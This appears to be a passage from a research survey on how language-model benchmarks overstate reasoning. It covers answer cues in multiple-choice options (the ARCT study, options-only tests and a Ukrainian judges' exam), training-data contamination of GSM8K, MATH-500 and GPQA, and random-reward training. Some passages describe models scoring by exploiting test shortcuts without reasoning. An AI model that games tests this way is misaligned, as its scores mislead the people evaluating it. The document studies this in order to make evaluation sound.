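Someone who hasn't read the question could still guess D, because it is the longest option and the only one that contains "may". Test writers have to defend the right answer, so they often word it more fully and cautiously than the wrong ones.

### From writing habit to shortcut

A writing habit becomes a shortcut when it recurs across many items and the solver can learn it. Training a model on items and their answers strengthens whatever produces correct answers, whether that is following the argument or preferring cautiously worded answers. A model can also learn the habit from a few worked examples in its prompt, or from exam papers in its general training data. If the test's writers had the same habit, the shortcut will raise the model's score.

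If the right answer is the longest option, a model can get the item right by picking long options instead of reasoning, which is a form of construct-irrelevant easiness. In Stanford AIMS Lab's equation, this belongs to N, the irrelevant factor that averaging over more items can't remove. Templates make the problem worse because they copy one writer's mistake into every item. If a template with a long, cautious right answer generates 400 items, all 400 will have the same cue. Shuffling the options won't help, because the cue moves with the right answer.

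### The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, published in 2018, shows how far such cues can take a model. Each item gives a claim and a reason for it, and the solver chooses which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. The right one is the warrant and the wrong one is the alternative. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give an example that runs roughly as follows:

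| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to search with Google |
| Warrant | Rival search engines do not send their users on to Google |
| Alternative | Every rival search engine sends its users on to Google |

If every rival redirected users to Google, people would have no real choice, and Google would look like a harmful monopoly after all. The test's designers wrote every alternative so that combining it with the reason supports the opposite of the claim. To choose correctly, a solver has to know that Google is a search engine and understand how consumer choice relates to monopoly.

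Niven and Kao trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on the task's 1,210 training items 20 times, each from a different random starting point. The best run scored 77% on the test, while people with no training in the task averaged about 80%. This was surprisingly good for a model that had not been given the background knowledge the items require, so Niven and Kao looked for words that might give the answers away.

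They measured each possible cue word *k* in three ways. Its applicability, α, is the number of items in which the word appears in one of the two statements but not the other, since only then can it help a solver choose. Its productivity, π, is the proportion of those items in which the statement containing the word is the right one. Its coverage, ξ, is the proportion of all *n* items to which the cue applies:

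π_k = (applicable items in which the statement with *k* is right) / α_k

ξ_k = α_k / n

With two statements to choose from, any cue with a productivity above 0.5 is worth using. The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64 over the whole dataset. A solver that picks the statement containing "not" whenever only one does, and guesses otherwise, would therefore expect to score

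0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

or about 57%, without reading the claim or the reason. On the test items alone, the word was less useful. Its productivity there was only 0.52, with a coverage of 0.77, so the same rule would score about 52%. One word clearly can't explain a score of 77%. But Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot", and a model can combine them. BERT in fact relied less on "not" than simpler models did, apparently because it had learned when other cues were better.

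To test how well BERT could score from such cues combined, Niven and Kao trained it on the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason. This left no argument to complete, yet the best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by about four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by about two. Niven and Kao added these gains to 71% and concluded that cues accounted for the whole 77%. The sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares only the best of 20 runs, and two gains measured separately need not add up. Adding either the reason or the claim lowered the median score.

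Their next, more convincing experiment added a mirrored copy of every item, made by negating the claim and swapping which statement was right. This works because each alternative supports the opposite claim. In the mirrored Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the right answer is that every rival sends its users on to Google. A solver that picks the statement with "not" gets one item in each pair right and the other wrong, whatever the cue's productivity in the original items. The same applies to every other cue within the statements. BERT, trained on the original items and tested on the mirrored set, scored 53% in its best run and 50% on average.

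Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is a fair description of these trained copies of BERT, but it doesn't show what the same model would have learned from better items, let alone what later models can do. Mirroring also didn't remove every shortcut. When they also included mirrored items in the training data, BERT scored above chance again by using combinations of words in the claim and the statements.

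### Hiding the question

Training BERT on the statements alone is a partial-input test, which removes information needed for reasoning and checks whether the model still scores above chance. In multiple-choice benchmarks, testers usually hide the question and show only the options.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction?*, were the first to show that large language models given only a few examples in the prompt could do well on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. They tried four open models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat always choosing the most common answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points. They found no sign that the models had memorised the answers. Judging each option separately didn't fully explain the results either, so the models seem to have compared the options with one another.

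A trained classifier can find cues that a model might miss when it is only prompted. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answers from the options alone, then tested it on questions it hadn't been trained on.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
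| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations) | 93% | 25% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |

Several of these benchmarks were meant to fix earlier ones. TruthfulQA v2 has only two options per question because solvers of the original could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, but the classifier scored higher on it than the 87% it scored on HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten by adding wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. This lowered the chance score but seems to have made the right answers easier to spot.

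These figures show how much information the options contain, but other models may not use all of it. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the MMLU-Pro options, without training it on them, it scored 23%.

### A judges' exam

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports the newest options-only results, from a study of 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes for candidates for appeal-court judgeships. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% with the questions hidden, compared with 25% expected by chance. Much of this score came from the 11.8% of items that the model answered correctly in all eight random option orders tested. Chance would produce almost no such items.

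An obvious fix is to discard the items a model can guess. Ovcharov dropped every item Haiku got right at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128. Haiku scored below chance on these. In August and November 2026, Ovcharov tested other models on the same items, still with the questions hidden. Models often choose some answer letters more than others, so the table also gives the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone.

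| Model | Options only | From letter preferences alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the items, and A was right for 29% of them, so its score in the first column doesn't show that it found any cues. Most of the other models Ovcharov tested also scored about what their letter preferences alone would produce. But GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got about half the items right, so removing the items that one model could guess did little to stop stronger models from guessing the rest.

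The strongest models may not have been using surface cues at all. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". A solver who knows Ukraine's civil code may recognise "minor" as the legal term. This is knowledge of the law, which the exam is supposed to test, but a solver who gets the item right this way hasn't applied that knowledge to the question. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the wording of each option, and found that copying from statutes explained little of the result.

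In the same hidden-question test on LEXam, a benchmark that includes multiple-choice questions from Swiss university law exams, GPT-5.6 scored only 22.8%, slightly below chance. LEXam's four-option items list several statements in the question, and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii", so there is nothing in the options to recognise when the question is hidden. In the Ukrainian exam, Ovcharov replaced the wrong answers with right answers from other items, and Sonnet's options-only score fell to 16.8%. This is so far below chance that the options must still contain a cue, since a solver could beat chance by avoiding whatever Sonnet would choose.

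It is less clear whether extended reasoning helps models guess. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), every reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning model when shown only the answer options, and Qwen3-32B beat random guessing by 13 points. But reasoning models also tend to be newer and better in other ways, which could explain the gap. When Ovcharov told the same model, Sonnet 4.6, to reason step by step, its score on a sample of the items rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek R1 reasoned at length about each item but scored about what its preference for certain answer letters would produce alone.

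### Removing the options

Removing the answer options also stops solvers from using cues in them. Chandak and colleagues had models answer questions in their own words, then had a second model check whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. They call this answer matching. The second model only has to compare two answers, not solve the problem.

They tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose free-form answers a program can check reliably. They then measured how well each way of testing agreed with the program about which problems the model had solved, with 1 again meaning perfect agreement. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a very small model doing the comparison, while multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice was wrong, the model had picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer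 without seeing the options. Not all of these cases were due to cues, since a model can also guess correctly by luck or work backwards from the options.

In a third format, the model judged each option separately as true or false. Its overall accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the format's agreement score was only 0.43. A test can therefore give a roughly correct overall accuracy and still misidentify which problems the model can solve.

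On two other benchmarks, switching to free-form answers changed the ranking of models. Some open models fell several places, while small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini rose. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20%. The benchmark was therefore still hard for the models of 2025, though it had seemed nearly solved in multiple-choice form.

Answer matching works only when a question has one right answer and makes sense without its options. More than half of the questions that Chandak and colleagues considered didn't meet this requirement, and those that did came disproportionately from science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get a vague answer, or several answers at once, marked correct. The method would suit the numerical answers of GSM8K better than the garden-centre item, which has many good answers.

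### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Cues can also come from the form of the question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models learn to associate a sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of parts of speech, with a subject area. In its opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same pattern of adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

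To control what models had learned, they built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts on Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, and the wording was deliberately vague. A country, for instance, completed a sentence saying that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" it. They trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on these sentences. They then tested the models on the same facts, either in the pattern from training or in one that belonged to another subject area. Further versions changed the words but kept the pattern, or kept the meaning but changed the pattern. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

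| Wording of the test sentence | Usual pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

When the pattern came from another area, accuracy on the first three kinds of wording fell by 37 to 54 points across the three model sizes. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference if the pattern stayed the same, but replacing them with random words did, so a familiar pattern wasn't enough by itself.

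The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on sentence patterns, but it probably exaggerates how much they normally do. A sentence that says only that a person has an association with something could be about a birthplace, a job or a native language. It was sensible for the models to use the pattern because it was the best clue to which fact the sentence called for.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they hadn't trained themselves. The task was to classify the mood of short messages. On prompts reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% for patterns they counted as familiar and 36% for the others. GPT-4o mini fell from 100% to 44%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. Some of the difference comes from the method itself. They counted a pattern as familiar only if the model had already given the right answer with it, so one would expect lower scores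 on the other patterns whatever the cause. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on these prompts, and they tested no reasoning models.

None of these tasks involved much reasoning, but the same mechanism could affect templated reasoning tasks. If a model has often encountered "Do the figures show that ...?" in items whose answer is that correlation isn't causation, the wording alone may trigger that answer, even in the lottery item, which ends with the same words but needs the opposite answer.

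### Inferring the missing question

A high options-only score, often taken as evidence that a benchmark is broken or that models cheat on it, may instead come from a solver working out what the hidden question was. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four options: a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A solver might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow cue. It might also guess that the question is about recycling and pick the can because it is the only item people routinely recycle.

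Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined the written reasoning of models that saw the answer options without the questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% where it answered incorrectly. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so they treat it as suggestive evidence.

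The *BenchMarker* study used a stricter criterion, counting an item as having a shortcut only if models chose the right option without seeing the question and also failed to guess what the question was. In TruthfulQA, models chose the right option on 83% of items, but only 6% met both conditions. Models may have remembered some of the questions they guessed correctly, since nearly half of TruthfulQA's items appear online. In HellaSwag, 31% of items still had shortcuts. Removing the items with shortcuts from all 12 benchmarks in the study left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

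Guessing a hidden question from its options takes skill and may well involve reasoning. Whether this skill is relevant to the construct depends on what the test is for. In a test of general knowledge, guessing may draw on much of the knowledge that the item was meant to measure. In a test of whether a solver can draw conclusions from stated facts, guessing is still a source of construct-irrelevant easiness, because the solver reaches the answer without using those facts.

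### Changing the question and keeping the cue

Even when the cues are shallow, a model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching people a task from examples that allow cheating. Learners have to rely on the cues if the examples leave out the context, but they may learn to do the task properly from the full examples.

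Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An older model, RoBERTa, could get 70% of the items in one dataset right from the second sentence alone. Srikanth and Rudinger took items that simple models could answer from cues, kept the second sentence and rewrote the first so that the right answer changed. In one original item, the first sentence described a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the second sentence, that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new version, the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the second sentence follows. A model that relied only on the second sentence would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

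RoBERTa, trained on both sentences, answered more than 70% of items correctly for most kinds of rewrite. It did worst, at 42%, on items where the correct answer had changed from "neither follows nor contradicts" to "follows". So it had learned to use the context in most cases, despite training on items full of cues. However, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and found that models with access to the full input sometimes still relied on cues in part of it.

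Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the same idea to multiple choice. They assembled 820 questions from existing benchmarks into pairs that shared the same two options but had different right answers. In one pair, the options were the sun and the rain, and each was the right answer to one question. A solver that looks only at the options can do no better than chance on these pairs. Twelve models ranked almost the same on them as on the original questions, so cues don't seem to explain any model's rank. But the ranking would also have stayed the same if all the models had relied on cues to a similar degree. It would be more informative to know how often each model answered both questions in a pair correctly.

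*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes that many questions share one pool of answers, so the right answer to one question is a wrong answer to the others. This makes it harder to judge options in isolation. The paper also proposes a version of the test without the context, such as the passage the questions are about, to measure how much of a model's score depends on that context.

A test with paired questions would also help to settle how GPT-5.6 answers the judges' exam. It got 95.8% of a sample of the filtered items right when it could see the questions, compared with about half when they were hidden. It must therefore use the question for many of the items it can't guess, but it may still guess the others from their options. To find out, a tester could keep the options of the items it can guess and write new questions that make a different option right. The garden-centre options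 already allow this. D is right for the 200 towns and A is right for the lottery, so a solver that chooses D because it is long and cautious will get only one of the two.

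## How earlier exposure turns a reasoning item into recall

A solver that has already seen an item, or something close to it, may be able to answer it without reasoning, even if the options contain no cues. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contain test items or close variants of them. Contamination is hard to avoid because most benchmarks are online, often with their answers. How much a model gains depends on how closely the training text resembles the test.

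### Four degrees of exposure

The answer to the GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. This problem could have appeared in a model's training in four ways.

| Training data contain | Example | What the model can then do | Do fresh names and numbers prevent this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact item | Janet's problem, word for word, with its answer | Repeat "18" | Yes |
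| A rephrased item | The same eggs and prices in other words, or in German | Recognise the problem and answer "18" | Yes |
| Other items from the same generator | Janet's problem with different numbers | Apply the same formula | No |
| The generator itself | A program that prints such problems without limit | Practise the formula until it rarely fails | No |

If the ducks lay 20 eggs, the answer becomes 26, and a model that recalls 18 gets it wrong. Benchmarks such as *GSM-Symbolic* change the names and numbers for this reason. But a model that has learned the formula will get 26 as easily as 18. Changing the numbers also gives incomplete protection when a model has seen the exact item or a rephrased version, since it may have memorized the worked solution and can redo it with the new numbers.

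Changing the names in the correlation item doesn't protect against any of the four forms of earlier exposure, because the verdict and most of the explanation stay the same. Changing details works only when the answer depends on them.

Practising on a generator can be legitimate. Pupils prepare for exams with past papers, and *REASONING GYM* offers its generators for training as well as testing. But if the score is meant to measure reasoning in general, familiarity with the task type makes items easier for reasons unrelated to that ability, a problem called construct-irrelevant easiness.

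### The contamination gap

Researchers can look for contamination by writing new items that match the exposed ones and measuring the contamination gap. This gap is a model's accuracy on the exposed items minus its accuracy on the new ones.

Suppose a model solves 850 of 1,000 public problems and 790 of 1,000 new ones. The gap is 85% − 79% = 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. This doesn't mean that the model memorised 6% of the public problems. If it memorised a share *m* of them and solves the rest at its usual rate *a*, then

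gap = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a* − *a* = *m*(1 − *a*)

With *a* at 0.79 and a gap of 0.06, *m* is about 0.29, so the model memorised about 29% of the problems, though it could have solved most of those anyway. If a stronger model that usually solves 97% had memorised just as many, its gap would be only 0.9 points. Memorised answers add little to a strong model's score, so a small gap doesn't show that the model never saw the test.

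Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured this gap for GSM8K. The team at Scale AI, which produces training data, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. It also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

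Several checks suggested that GSM1k and GSM8K matched. When 19 people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new problems may have been slightly easier. Two models too old to have trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

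Accuracy on the new GSM1k problems was up to 8% lower. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them at almost every size. But accuracy barely dropped for the strongest models of 2024, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Even models with large drops could solve unfamiliar problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, for example, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k.

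Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the small gaps of the strongest models. Developers may have filtered these models' training data more carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers think the second is more likely, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. The formula above also supports the second explanation, since memory can add little to the score of a model that can already solve nearly every problem.

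They also checked whether models with larger gaps gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items, as one would expect if those items had been in the training data. The rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.36. One model with a large gap gave the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models, whose public training data include a few GSM8K items, had almost no gap. Developers can also create a gap without training on test items, by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

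### Searching the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for passages that also appear in the test, such as runs of 13 words. This finds exact copies, but Arena, which runs a public ranking of models, warns that paraphrasing or translating an item is enough to get it past the search. Outsiders can't run the search unless the developer publishes the training data.

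The Olmo 3 models come with public training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a 1% sample of the early training data and all of the later, more specialised data for what they call semantic duplicates, which set the same task as a test item in different words, or a more general task that includes it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

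The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions, so it would be odd to call that a leaked test. A more serious finding concerned Olmo 3, whose developers had reported results on the logic benchmark ZebraLogic. Its reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the benchmark's test puzzles. The developers have since corrected the error.

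A similar mistake came to light in July 2026 with Soofi S, an open model for German and English built by a publicly funded German consortium. Its developers disclose in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) that its training data included paraphrased questions from GPQA, in English and in machine-translated German. Some were from GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions on which they had evaluated the model.

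The developers had meant to paraphrase only the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but its test questions carry the default label "train" on Hugging Face, the site that hosts them. The software that assembled the data relied on that label, so it included the test questions. People outside the project noticed them in the published dataset soon after release.

During the last main phase of training, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the paraphrased questions entered the data. This gain of 11.1 points looked normal because the model also gained 18.3 points on a programming benchmark and 9.0 on science and mathematics questions from MMLU over the same phase. Nobody knows how much of the GPQA Diamond gain came from the paraphrased questions, because no copy of the model was trained without them.

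Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison. They also found that three other benchmarks had entered the training data in the same way, though they had reported no scores on those. They now check each dataset against a list of the portions approved for training, which addresses the cause. They also search for shared runs of words, but this would probably have missed most of these paraphrases.

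The training data for Soofi S also deliberately included paraphrased training questions from many other benchmarks. This doesn't break any rules, but it means the model's scores on those benchmarks partly reflect practice on the same type of item.

### Completing a truncated problem

When the training data are secret, a tester can show a model the beginning of a problem and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with some of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In one example from MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, they gave only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A Qwen model completed the original question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7, while Llama produced a different question.

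The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On truncated problems from LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, Qwen got only 2% right. Mathematical skill doesn't easily explain this pattern, since it doesn't reveal the missing part of a question.

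When shown the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 5 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, an exam held after the model's release, and Llama completed 3. Some endings are easy to guess, so the test needs to cut the text fairly early and include problems newer than the model for comparison. The test can also miss a model that trained on a paraphrase, because the model may produce the answer but not the original wording. It can't detect training on other items from the same generator.

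Wu and colleagues ran the test to explain a strange result in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward is normally 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but earlier experiments had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. The Qwen result seemed to suggest that a model could get better at reasoning without learning which answers were right.

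Most of the apparent improvement came from the Qwen model adapting to the chat format used in the experiments, not from getting better at mathematics. The untrained model handled that format badly, and its starting score was much higher without it.

Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to memorisation. The training method stops pushing a token's probability in one direction once it has moved more than 20% from its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 therefore stays roughly between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards only move it around within that range. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the probability tends to drift upwards. Memorised answers consist mostly of such high-probability tokens, so even random rewards can make a model more likely to produce those answers.

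To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

The new problems also differed from MATH-500 in that many answers were long decimals and the model earned partial rewards for coming close. New competition problems, such as those in LiveMathBench, make a better comparison. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only marginally on LiveMathBench after training with random rewards. It also finds signs of contamination in the later Qwen3-8B, but none in the Llama and OLMo models it tested.

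Memory may not explain every score change that follows training with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also treats Minerva-Math, another problem set, as contaminated, because scores on it changed sharply after such training. Yet in the truncation test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of Minerva-Math's 272 problems when given the first 60% of each. Either the model had seen those problems in different wording or its score changed for another reason. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The paper also treats its own training problems as absent from Qwen's training data. Even if its account of the mechanism is right, a gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence of better reasoning in a model that can recite much of the test.

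### Comparing older and newer questions

Another common check compares a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training data end. A drop on the later questions suggests that the model had seen some of the earlier ones. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) show how easily this drop disappears. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their training data ended.

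Results differed when models had to fill in missing words in the abstracts. On one set of papers, Llama 3.1 405B scored 48.1% on the earlier abstracts and 42.9% on the later ones. On a second set, the scores of three models dropped less, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. A drop that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of contamination also disappeared when o4-mini rewrote the programming problems, although the same code still solved them.

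So a model may have seen the source even if its score doesn't drop, though the lack of a drop may mean that having seen it helped little. For 40 papers known to be in the training data of an OLMo 2 model, the team estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. This suggests that rewriting makes a memorised text less useful as well as harder to detect.

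### Training on the generator

These checks are little use when a model has practised on a generator, because the model doesn't need to have seen the test items. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this with knights and knaves puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. Each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out which is which from their statements. A program generated puzzles with two to eight characters, solved them and made slightly altered versions with different solutions. It can produce about 10^24 different puzzles with eight characters.

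Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size and calculated a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of the puzzles a model solves that it still solves after a small change. A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 45 of those 90 after a statement changes, scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On the eight-character puzzles from training, scores reached about 0.5. The models also usually failed when the puzzle redefined knights as liars.

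The score reflects random errors as well as memorisation. A solver that reasons correctly 80% of the time, with errors falling at random, would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without memorising anything. The stronger evidence of memorisation is that the models generally scored higher on training puzzles than on new ones.

But the models also learned something general, since training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-character puzzles at first, but solved 52% of new ones after training on the answers to 10,000 of them, without any working. It can't have recalled those solutions, because there are so many possible puzzles. As training went on, Llama3-8B memorised more puzzles, but of the puzzles it solved, it failed a smaller share after a small change. The models memorised puzzles and learned a method at the same time, so evidence of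 one doesn't rule out the other.

Comparing a model's accuracy on seen and unseen items can miss the effect of training on a benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues trained an Olmo 3 model on half of the items they used from MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries and similar story puzzles, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model hadn't seen, so a tester comparing the two would find no contamination gap.

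Accuracy on another set of detective stories didn't improve, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned only how to do MuSR. But the model was close to chance on that set to begin with (28%, compared with about 24% for guessing), so the stories may instead have been too hard for it. The comparison for logic puzzles was even weaker evidence, because it used school science questions.

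When rephrased MuSR items made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, a rate based on the duplicates found in Olmo 3's data, accuracy on unseen items rose by 10 to 11 points. The search for duplicates found none from MuSR in the data it covered, so this result does not show that exposure raised Olmo 3's published scores.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If leaked items were the main reason that benchmark scores rise, secret tests should stay difficult for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for this among 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest level anyone has observed. To measure this, they divide the difference between the first and fifth best scores by its estimated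 uncertainty, which gives *R*, and calculate

saturation = exp(−*R*²)

The result is close to 1 when the top five are practically tied. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The top scores on GPQA Diamond are also close. As of September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists its three best models at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

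Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. The 14 templated benchmarks also didn't differ significantly from the 46 others. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of items. The effect of item count is partly built into the measure, because more items reduce the estimated uncertainty, which lowers the saturation score even if the models' results stay the same.

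However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Keeping benchmarks private could therefore have a large benefit that is undetectable in a sample this small.

If private benchmarks do saturate as fast as public ones, that would weaken the idea that leaks are the main reason benchmarks stop being useful, since models may reach the top of both by learning the task. It would not show that contamination is harmless, or explain Qwen's ability to recite MATH-500 or the gaps that some models showed on GSM1k. Keeping a test private also protects only against exposure to its items. Once its format and a few sample questions are public, developers can write or generate thousands more like them.

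A better comparison would pair each public benchmark with a private one of the same difficulty, as GSM8K was paired with GSM1k. Keeping the second benchmark private is difficult, though. To test commercial models, the GSM1k team had to send its questions to the companies that ran those models, so it held back a few problems in case the rest leaked.

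## What rewritten versions of the same problem show

Writing a matched second benchmark by hand, as the GSM1k team did, is slow. Rewriting the first one is quicker. A tester keeps the underlying problem, changes the names, numbers or wording, and compares a model's accuracy on these variants with its accuracy on the originals. Janet's egg problem, whose solution is (x − y − z) × u, could change in three ways:

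| Change | New version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Omar's hens lay 16 eggs a day. He eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. | 18 |
| Numbers | Janet's ducks lay 23 eggs a day. She eats two, bakes with five and sells the rest at $3 each. | 48 |
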